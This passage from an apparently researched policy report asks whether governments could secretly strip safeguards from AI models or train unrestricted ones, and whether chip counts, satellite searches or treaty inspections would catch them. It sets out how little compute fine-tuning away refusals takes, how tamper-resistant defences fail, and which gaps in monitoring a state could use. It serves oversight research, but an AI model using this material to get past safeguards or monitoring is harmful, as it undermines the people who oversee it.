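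In a second case, however, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the exclusion of Claude under a different law, from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "had ample support" for finding a national-security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Vincent reported that by September the Pentagon was already close to moving all its classified AI work to other companies' models.

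The most useful evidence for the sceptics came from the California case. Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically, see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once it was in place. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have had no direct way to find out. Biddle reports that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the US military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he replied that he did not know.

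### A contract for a model that rarely refuses

Records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI come closer to showing the removal of safeguards. On 8 September 2026, The Intercept published *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, based on files it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. One file, a version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003, required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates".

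It is less clear what OpenAI agreed to. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of P00003 that day. OpenAI denies agreeing to the clause. Its spokesperson said that the Pentagon had proposed the wording in an early draft and removed it when the company objected. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing it received was labelled "draft". A government lawyer confirmed that the file was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Days after that, the lawyer said the file was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, without saying when. The Pentagon says that the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with OpenAI.

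The files are good evidence that the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse, but weak evidence that it got one. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed in the article. A later version of the contract, which OpenAI signed on 27 February to cover classified networks, has the same "Mission Models" heading, but the government redacted all the text beneath it.

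Even the request falls well short of an unrestricted model. "Minimal" still allows for some refusals, and the paperwork doesn't specify which ones the Pentagon wanted to avoid. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the phrase probably meant few or no safeguards. But governments also have innocent reasons to want fewer refusals. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

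Detection is harder if agencies routinely ask for fewer refusals, because an outsider who finds one more request learns very little from it. A government that wanted an unrestricted model could make the same kind of request repeatedly, adding one exception at a time.

If OpenAI is right that the clause came from a draft that preceded the signed agreement, the Pentagon had asked for it by 6 February. The public found out on 8 September, seven months later. Engineers need far less time than that to alter an existing model, and by September the military had been free to use OpenAI's services on its classified networks for half a year.

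### How these cases reached the public

The obvious reply is that both stories came out. Despite its cleared staff, secrecy law and enormous budget, the Pentagon could not keep its negotiations with two companies private. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and said so publicly. Its lawsuit then forced the government to produce internal documents, including the four-page memorandum behind the designation, which the company had not seen before it sued. The Intercept's lawsuit produced more than 400 pages about four AI companies. If the Pentagon's account is right, readers learned about the "minimal refusal rates" clause because officials released the wrong file.

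Large bureaucracies make mistakes like that often enough to worry any government with a secret. In these cases, citizens and foreign intelligence services learned the same thing from the newspapers at the same time. This was much better for citizens than a rival's spies finding out and keeping quiet.

But the government can prevent a public quarrel by choosing a supplier that will not start one. Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Google, OpenAI and xAI quickly agreed to put their models on classified networks. OpenAI's principles for national-security partnerships leave hard choices about force and privacy to governments, provided they are accountable to their publics and act within the rule of law, though OpenAI says its contract still rules out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous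 weapons. The outcome of Anthropic's refusal may also discourage other companies from refusing openly.

Records law also has limits. The government blacked out much of what it gave The Intercept, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. According to Biddle, the redactions covered an entire section of OpenAI's contract headed "System Oversight". In September, the outlet was still waiting for the contracts covering the other companies' work on classified networks. Courts may be reluctant to go further. When the Washington appeals court refused in April to suspend Claude's exclusion, it did not want judges managing how the military obtained vital AI technology "during an active military conflict". Courts may well be just as reluctant to intervene over safeguards.

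These protections are weaker in many other countries. Britain has independent courts and a records law, but that law exempts all information from or about its intelligence agencies. China's disclosure rules exclude state secrets, and its 2017 intelligence law requires companies and citizens to assist intelligence work and keep its secrets. A Chinese laboratory could hardly refuse its government in public and then sue. Chinese citizens would have almost no chance of finding out about a secret model, and foreign governments would depend on their own spies or a defector.

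Even in the United States, both stories became public because the Pentagon was dealing with private companies. A government that altered a published model in its own laboratory would have no supplier who could object and no supply contract that a journalist could request.

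## How small a trace removing safeguards leaves

Removing the safeguards from an existing model takes so little equipment that the work could fit in one room, and most ways of detecting training would miss it. People who expect secret AI projects to be discovered are mostly thinking of frontier training, and they largely agree with skeptics that this kind of alteration is hard to detect. They disagree about how much that matters, because a state that alters a model presumably wants to use it, and heavy use is harder to hide.

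### A worked example

Researchers usually estimate the computation in a training run with a simple formula:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and parts of words it processes during training. For each token, the chips perform about one multiplication and one addition per weight, then about four more operations to work out how to adjust that weight. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, and the formula counts only these "active" parameters.

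Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters on 300 million tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. An H100 can in theory perform 989 trillion operations a second at a common level of precision, but a real training run might manage about 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. At this speed, the run would take 125 hours on one H100, or about 16 on a standard server with eight of them.

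The figure of 300 million tokens is deliberately high. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used about that many in its heaviest attack on a safeguard meant to survive fine-tuning. Removing ordinary refusals usually takes far fewer tokens.

Training a frontier model takes far more computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The eight-chip server would need 30 years to do that much. A developer would need about 3,200 H100s to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, and they would draw around four megawatts before cooling. The server draws about ten kilowatts, so removing the safeguards would use roughly as much electricity as an average American home uses in five or six days.

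Memory may be a bigger constraint than speed. All of a model's weights have to fit in the chips' memory, including those inactive for a given token, and a server with eight H100s holds 640 gigabytes. A trillion-weight model takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so just loading it would take four such servers. Retraining every weight would take several times more memory, although common shortcuts reduce this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that fine-tuning and running the largest published models requires substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors, and a determined state is about as well resourced as any.

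### Rules written for bigger runs

Laws and proposals often use total computation to decide which training runs to scrutinize. Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Act classes such a model as posing systemic risk. The worked example uses more than 55,000 times less computation than that threshold. The gap between the example and today's frontier models is even larger, since Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months.

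A capable model may well have crossed that line when its developer first trained it, so the more useful thing to know is whether altering it triggers any new duty. Under the European Commission's guidelines, people who modify a model become its legal "provider" only if they change it significantly. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original training computation. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, those who can't estimate the original figure for a systemic-risk model can use a third of 10²⁵ instead. Removing a model's refusals would come nowhere near either figure. (A purely military model would be outside the Act anyway.)

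The draft agreement on superintelligence is much stricter, but the example would still fall below all its computation limits. The agreement bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and, for models that existed before it, further training above 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need neither approval nor a report.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Size relative to the worked example |
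|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement: approval and monitoring | 10²² | 56 times |
| Draft agreement: ban on further training of older models | 10²³ | 560 times |
| Draft agreement: ban on new training runs | 10²⁴ | 5,600 times |
| EU: modifier becomes a provider, if the original figure is unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 18,500 times |
| EU: presumption of high-impact capabilities | 10²⁵ | 55,600 times |

The European Commission also has a much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, which its *General FAQ* gives as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all. The example is below this figure too, by a factor of 560.

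The draft agreement also requires any group of connected chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor it. A server with eight H100s is half that size. The memory limit could catch a state with a very large model, because a trillion weights at two bytes each would not fit in the 1,280 gigabytes that 16 H100s hold. But they would fit at one byte each, at least for running the model, and many operators already compress models this much to save money.

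These gaps are deliberate. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building more capable AI. According to its commentary, nobody can prevent people from using weights they have already downloaded, so the agreement is aimed only at preventing large modifications. The limit was set at 10²² partly so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident. A run of that size would take 16 H100s a week at full rated speed, or about two and a half weeks at the 40% assumed above.

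Negotiators could set a lower threshold, but to cover the worked example they would have to monitor runs that a single H100 can complete in five days. That would mean overseeing a huge number of small companies and university departments. The example also uses less than a fifth of the 10²¹ FLOP that Scher associates with clusters too small for anyone to find reliably. A treaty could still ban removing safeguards regardless of the computation involved, but inspectors would need another way to detect violations.

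### Whether safeguards survive further training

A developer could in principle make the trace larger by building safeguards that are hard to remove. Researchers have tried many ways to do this, with poor results so far. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at best hope to make the work laborious.

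People who invent a defence often report that it resists fine-tuning on thousands or even tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack such defences, the best last only several hundred steps, and many fail within dozens. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the same figure for the best defences. With batches as large as those in *Deep Ignorance*, 300 steps come to about ten million tokens, which the eight-chip server in the example would process in half an hour.

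One explanation is that safety training leaves most of the model unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes an argument that this training often acts as a "wrapper" around existing abilities. Further training can remove the wrapper without teaching the model anything new. Defences that go deeper tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge, so developers have a commercial reason not to use them.

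However, *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that major developers have begun to use tamper-resistant techniques in real releases. OpenAI reported that its published gpt-oss models did not reach its high-risk capability thresholds even after hostile fine-tuning. This is reassuring about how dangerous those models could become, but it doesn't show that they still refused harmful requests after the fine-tuning. The same report warns that researchers still struggle to measure how robust safeguards are, so defences could be better than the published tests suggest.

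A state also has advantages over the attackers in these studies. It needs only one successful copy, it can try as often as it likes, and if an attempt ruins the model it can start again from the original file. It can do all of this offline.

A state may not even have to remove the safeguards itself. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of published text models to disable their safeguards, and many of these are free to download. A cautious state might not trust a file from an anonymous stranger, who could have hidden something in it. But if it did use one, outsiders looking for evidence that the state had fine-tuned a model would find none.

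Suppliers who want more control could keep part of the model on their own servers or tie it to particular secure hardware. Casper and colleagues discuss both methods as ways to release a model gradually, but consider them immature. A defence ministry is unlikely to want a classified system that stops working when it loses contact with a company's servers. Running the model in encrypted form might avoid that problem, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than the model in the example.

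### Filtering out knowledge

The best results so far come from leaving dangerous material out of a model's training. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They searched the training text for terms related to biological threats and, in the strictest version, dropped every document with at least two of them. This removed 8% to 10% of the documents. In a less strict version, a small model checked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

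The filtered models had much less knowledge of the targeted topics but performed about as well as before on everything else. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after training.

This attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. If each run took that long, the chips worked at about a quarter of the speed assumed in the worked example. At that speed, an eight-chip server would need two and a half days for the alteration instead of 16 hours, which is still very little time. O'Brien and colleagues say that 300 million tokens "is not a very large amount", and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run many more. They think good data might be a bigger obstacle. The biology material they used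 came from a project that had cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. A state with a biological weapons programme would have the money and the documents.

Filtering limits what a model knows, but a model is unrestricted mostly because it is willing to obey. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific facts because they are precise and appear in only a small share of documents. A tendency to go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on particular facts, so there is no small set of documents to remove. In other research, models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to manipulate. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also not trained as chatbots, so the experiment did not test whether refusals survive.

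Filtering training data also does not stop a model from using information supplied in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant passage with each question, the filtered models answered well. An additional safeguard prevented this, but no combination of safeguards they tested withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

Later studies make filtering look more promising. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The effect grew with model size. With whole documents filtered, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Models still had to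 be fine-tuned afterwards to refuse medical questions, although filtering made that training more effective.

In addition to filtering, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeatedly pushed the model away from medical text while it was learning everything else. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers a model had to train on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about a billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed 0.1 million tokens, and one with the added suppression needed 2.1 million. Both figures are far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things, so the gap doesn't mean that filtering has become less effective.

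By the standard formula, training a model this small on 2.1 million tokens would take an H100 about half a minute. The advantage over filtering alone grew quickly, however, from 3 times for the smallest model Glarou and Jaggi tested to 20 times for the largest. If that growth continued up to frontier size, restoring the missing knowledge might become a serious project, but this is a guess, because the largest model in any of these three studies has 6.9 billion parameters.

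Filtering could therefore make some secret projects easier to detect. A state that started from a filtered model and wanted help with biological weapons would have to collect specialist documents and involve people who understood them, and those people might talk. A state that wanted to monitor its citizens would not face these obstacles, because picking out a dissident's messages takes much the same skills as sorting customer complaints, and a developer can't filter those skills out of a model it hopes to sell. Hacking is somewhere in between, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list it as an open problem.

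### Whether use would give the model away

Companies that host AI models have caught governments misusing them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed the Chinese state was sponsoring had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity on its own service, banned the accounts and warned the victims. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that the Russian operators had used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and that the Iranian operators had published articles under the names of seven invented journalists.

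Anthropic and OpenAI could do this because the operators' requests passed through their systems. When a state runs its own copy, no provider sees the requests. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers who publish a model's weights look for indirect signs of misuse, such as similar abuse of hosted models. Those signs might give a developer some idea of what criminals are doing with its published models, but they would reveal little about a single copy on a classified network.

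The effects of a secret model might still be visible, since victims discover cyberattacks and journalists expose propaganda. According to OpenAI, the Russian campaign had a front research centre in Latin America with local staff, which a reporter could have visited without OpenAI's help. But this kind of evidence reveals the operation without showing what kind of model was behind it. The hackers in Anthropic's report used a model with its safeguards in place and got around them by disguising the purpose of the work. A victim who finds signs of AI in an attack can't tell whether the attackers tricked an ordinary model or built an unrestricted one.

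Better forensic tools would help if a copy of the model leaked. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that can show whether two models had separate origins, and identifying marks that developers can build into a model's weights. A journalist who received a file from an insider could use these to show that the model came from a particular company's, then ask it a few questions to see whether it refused anything. This would make a government's denial much less convincing. But the tests require a copy of the model, so they are more useful for disclosure than for finding the project.

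Heavy use would leave a much larger physical trace than the alteration. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, because the chips don't have to compute adjustments to the weights. If a state used the model in the example to read the messages of 100 million people, each writing 1,000 tokens a day, it would need 2 × 10²² FLOP a day, more than 100 times what the whole alteration took. At the speed assumed earlier, this would take nearly 600 H100s running continuously. Monitoring a population the size of China's would take about 8,000.

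The state could reduce these numbers considerably by having a much smaller model choose which messages to examine more closely. But even 60 chips would be well over the draft agreement's limit for an undeclared cluster, so the state would have to hide them or lie about their use. A project could therefore stay within every limit while its engineers altered the model, then start breaking the rules when officials began using it. Monitors would have a better chance of detecting the project at that point, but the state would already have its model.

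Wide use also requires more technicians to keep the system running, analysts to read its reports, and police to act on them. Anyone who can type questions into the model may notice that it never refuses. The state can limit this by giving most of its staff only the results, such as a list of names. Officers with such a list would know that someone was reading private messages, which might prompt one of them to call a lawyer or a newspaper. But they couldn't tell whether the software had ever had safeguards.

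A few hackers sharing one or two servers would avoid nearly all of this. The foreign governments they attacked would be best placed to notice, but their security services would be looking for the intruders and would have little reason to ask which model the intruders had used.

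## Whether undeclared chips can be found

A state needs a lot of chips to train a new unrestricted model, or to run an altered one on a whole population's messages. To keep such a project secret under an oversight regime, it would probably have to leave those chips out of its declarations. Outsiders can look for undeclared chips by counting chips between the factory and the data centre to see whether any are missing, or by searching for the buildings that house them.

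A count can show that 50,000 chips are missing, but not where they went. Satellite images and electricity records can reveal a large data centre, but they usually don't show who uses it or what for.

### Why researchers prefer to count

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers because they consider the images less robust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* goes further, arguing for tracking chips instead of data centres.

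A state could make undeclared chips harder to find by splitting a large data centre into small ones. Google has already trained models across several sites. A state that needed 100,000 H100s could put 5,000 in each of 20 places, and each site would draw about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think a state could afford this even if it made training 30% more expensive, and that it could probably hide each site if it already had the chips. The sites might not need the public grid, since small reactors could power them. The US Navy has at least 100 reactors at sea, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

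Searching for data centres would also turn up many irrelevant ones. More than 80% of the electricity data centres use goes to work other than AI. Some data centres run governments' classified networks, so officials would resist letting inspectors in, even though the inspectors would only be looking for AI chips.

Chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 relevant factories. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. If inspectors couldn't track a factory's output, governments could shut it down.

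These measures work best for chips that nobody has made yet. For chips already sold, verifiers would have to reconstruct several years of sales. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives a fairly optimistic assessment of this, arguing that even classified government programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

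Records of who owns AI chips still have large gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, could name the companies that owned 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but the paper estimates that about a million would remain unaccounted for, and gives this figure as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

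Finding undeclared chips also depends on who holds the records. The US government can demand Nvidia's sales figures, but China would need a treaty or espionage to see them. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that the US Commerce Department collect chipmakers' customer information in a registry, partly to help intelligence agencies. Americans would learn very little about their own government's chips from such a registry unless the government published it.

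### What smuggling reveals about counting

American export controls provide the best evidence on how well counting chips works against people who want to defeat it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's. It is also more than twice the top of the range that Plan A allows for a covert Chinese diversion.

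Epoch AI reached this figure by two methods. The first starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Researchers collected allegations from indictments and news investigations, covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this number to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000.

Two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company, which sent much of it on to China. The other shows the simplest form of chip counting. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. It is unclear whether the missing chips, roughly 50,000, went to China.

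The second method starts with the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers in 2024 (between 38 and 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who didn't use a dealer. Its central estimate was about 700,000 chips.

The two results are close, but each has such a wide range that the agreement is only mildly reassuring. Similar estimates from the Center for a New American Security and ChinaTalk add little independent support, because ChinaTalk built on the Center's figures and Epoch AI took much of its second method from the same source.

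The most important number in the first method is the share of smuggling that is detected, and Epoch AI's central assumption is about 25%. Nobody can measure this share directly without knowing how much smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch AI looked at estimates for other crimes, which are about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It thinks chip smuggling resembles these crimes more than it resembles drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can search the accounts for earlier shipments.

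This is a sensible guess rather than a measurement of how well chip counting works. Epoch AI considers rates from 10% to 80% plausible in its main text, though a note gives 10% to 60%. At 10%, the known cases would imply eight times as much smuggling as at 80%.

A treaty would change the smugglers' situation a good deal. They were evading American export law, but it is legal to sell these chips inside China, so dealers advertised online and reporters could contact them. No foreign inspector was checking the chips in Chinese data centres against a declaration. Under a treaty, a chip found without papers would be evidence of a violation, and the Chinese government would have promised to look for it.

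But a government would also be a much better smuggler. It doesn't need to advertise, and it can tell its own customs officers what to ignore. Private smugglers have managed fairly well with simple tricks. The Wire China describes a ring that switched to warehouses around New York after losing a shipment to American agents in Atlanta. Investigators allege that workers at the warehouses relabelled Nvidia chips with the name of a fake company. A state that already owns chips legally doesn't have to get them past a foreign border, because it can leave some of them out of its declaration.

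Smuggling is only one way chips escape a count. IFP estimates that controls by the United States and its allies give the United States 50 to 100 times China's capacity to produce AI computing power, but only about ten times as much computing power to use. It attributes the gap to approved sales, smuggling, foreign factories that may be supplying Chinese front companies, and Chinese developers who rent American chips abroad. According to the White House, a Chinese company trained Kimi K3, one of the country's best models, on Nvidia chips in Thailand, where inspectors counting only the chips inside China would have missed them.

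### Looking for the buildings

Epoch AI also runs the most thorough public search for AI data centres. Its *Methodology* explains that researchers start from news stories, company announcements and rumours, then search satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three. The researchers count the cooling fans and measure their diameter to estimate how much power the computers use, and from that they estimate the number of chips. In the United States they can often check the result against permits, because owners need air-pollution permits to install diesel generators.

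Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn without inspectors. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks the site from October 2023, when builders began clearing the land. The researchers concluded that the first building was running in June 2025, partly because coloured smears in a satellite image indicated that the fans were turning. Parked cars helped them date the opening of another building. By August 2026, they estimated that the site had 170 megawatts of power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips.

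Horinger was built openly. Work began with an official ceremony, and the local government announced the completion of a later building. A state building a site this size in secret would avoid such publicity, but it would still have to get rid of 170 megawatts of heat.

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its map covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* gave the figure as 15% in November 2025, so a small team roughly tripled its estimated coverage in about a year. Epoch AI concentrates on large data centres that opened in 2024 or later, and hardly any of their owners were trying to hide them, so the 46% doesn't measure the chance of finding a hidden site.

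A secret project could exploit the known gaps in detection. Epoch AI says it misses obscure sites, and that many data centres under 100 megawatts could together provide significant computing power. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside. Even when Epoch AI's researchers know everything about a building, they may not know who is using it.

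The map also covers some countries much better than others. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites mapped at the time were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. American citizens and journalists can look up far more about data centres in their own country than their Chinese counterparts can. However, American intelligence agencies have better satellites than Epoch AI can rent, and may know of many more Chinese sites.

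Whether undeclared chips can be found depends more on size than on anything else. The first three rows of this table follow *How to Catch a GPU*, and the last row covers a single server, which could be used to remove a model's safeguards.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible from outside | Sites it could be confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, odd on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 data centres of at least this size |
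| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | At least 10,000 data centres and millions of other businesses |
| 8 | 0.01 megawatts | Nothing | Almost any building with electricity |

The 10-megawatt threshold comes from one open-source experiment, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and a spy agency could well do better. But none of those data centres was disguised. A state could put its AI chips inside an ordinary data centre, or next to a smelter or paper mill that draws steady power day and night. Under the draft agreement on superintelligence, inspectors could enter and check any site with unexplained power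 use. A foreign government with only the electricity figures would be left with many possible sites.

### A state that makes its own chips

China is building a chip industry that doesn't depend on American suppliers. If it succeeds, foreign sales records will become less useful for estimating how many chips it has.

That industry is still small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026. These are equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship by the same measure. Huawei's most powerful chip has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei has since brought its next chip forward by nine months, to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the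 state-run Global Times.

Much of the 2026 output also relies on foreign parts, many of them stockpiled or smuggled. The scarcest is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory of this kind, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

These numbers are more reassuring to a rival worried about losing a race than to anyone looking for a secret project, because about a ninth of Huawei's 2026 output would be enough for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

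Chip factories are hard to hide. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a covert factory for frontier chips is infeasible today, and any future one would probably be easier to find than the data centres it supplied. In principle, the companies that sell chipmaking machines also know where they delivered them. But Fortune (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, for illegally shipping $126 million of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. It can also be unclear who owns a factory. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust* (2026) repeats claims that Huawei controls at least 11 chip factories through state-owned fronts, which Huawei denies.

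The number of working chips a factory produces is harder to know. Factories print many processors, or dies, on each silicon wafer, and some are faulty. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast in 2025 that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Estimating how many working chips those wafers would produce requires knowing the yield, the share of dies that work. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's yield is well below TSMC's.

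If half the dies work but the state tells inspectors that only 40% do, it could remove a fifth of the good ones and its declared figures would still add up. Inspectors could prevent this by watching the factory test its chips. They would have time to set up, since each Huawei chip takes about eight months to get from blank wafer to finished product. But they would need permanent access to some of China's most sensitive factories.

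Without that access, outsiders can only estimate chip output from the inputs. Epoch AI did this by working out how much memory Huawei could get from each source, and its result matched a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own plans. However, its range extends to 6% of Nvidia's output, and the gap between that and its central estimate could be several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, so a state could divert 100,000 without pushing the total outside the range.

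Foreign manufacturers have also lost track of chips. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC despite the export controls. TSMC presumably knew how many dies it had made, but not who would end up with them.

### Large clusters and single servers

An oversight regime could plausibly find a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. On one site, the cluster would draw more than 100 megawatts and look something like Horinger. Spread over 20 sites, it would be much harder to see, but the state would still have to obtain the chips, and a treaty that put inspectors in chip factories could make that difficult within a few years. Today's records alone would probably not reveal that the chips were missing, because they leave about ten times as many unaccounted for.

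The odds of detection fall quickly below that size. A three-month training run that reached the EU's threshold would draw only around four megawatts, so a state content with a model well behind the frontier could train one in a building that satellites might miss.

Using an altered model for mass surveillance is a similar case. Monitoring a population the size of China's might take a cluster of 8,000 H100s, which is close to the size that satellites can pick out. Unlike training, though, reading messages doesn't require fast connections between sites, because each server can work through its own share. The state could put 1,000 chips in each of eight buildings, with cooling equipment no more conspicuous than a supermarket's.

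Finding a single eight-chip server is not plausible. The 99 data centres in a recent version of Epoch AI's map have an average capacity of about 200 megawatts, roughly 20,000 times what such a server draws. Eight chips would also fall within the rounding error of any national inventory.

Counting hardware can constrain a state that has to train a new frontier model, but it does almost nothing to constrain one that alters a model it already has. Better records would not change this, because engineers could make the alterations over a weekend on a declared server that inspectors had already counted.

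## Whether monitored chips would show what they are used for

If the state declared all its chips and let monitors into its data centres, the monitors would only have to check that the chips do what the state claims.

Monitors could learn a lot from declared chips. In one recent experiment, a sensor on a chip's power supply detected within seconds that the chip had started training a model when it was supposed to be doing something else. It is much harder to tell what the training is for, and removing safeguards is only one of many reasons to fine-tune a model.

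### What monitors could measure

The simplest measurement is of a chip's power draw. Training adjusts the model's weights after each batch of examples, so the power draw repeats in a regular pattern. Running a finished model to answer requests (inference) produces a different pattern. A sensor can detect the difference without reading any data.

Network taps collect much more, including the prompts going into a group of servers and the answers coming out. States would be reluctant to show those to a rival.

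Logs can help if the state commits to them in advance by giving the monitors a hash of each record, a short string of characters calculated from its contents. The monitors can't reconstruct the record from the hash, but if the state later changes the record, the two will no longer match. When the monitors re-run a random sample of the work, they can compare the results with a fixed record.

Monitoring methods that reveal less about what chips are doing also give away fewer secrets. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research group FAR.AI on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes the coarseness of power sensors as an advantage for this reason when the states involved are rivals.

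### Detecting training from a chip's current

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested electrical monitoring against an operator who tries to hide training. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200, a close relative of the H100, and recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 measurements a second. During that time the chip was idle, ran a small language model, trained it openly, and trained it in disguise.

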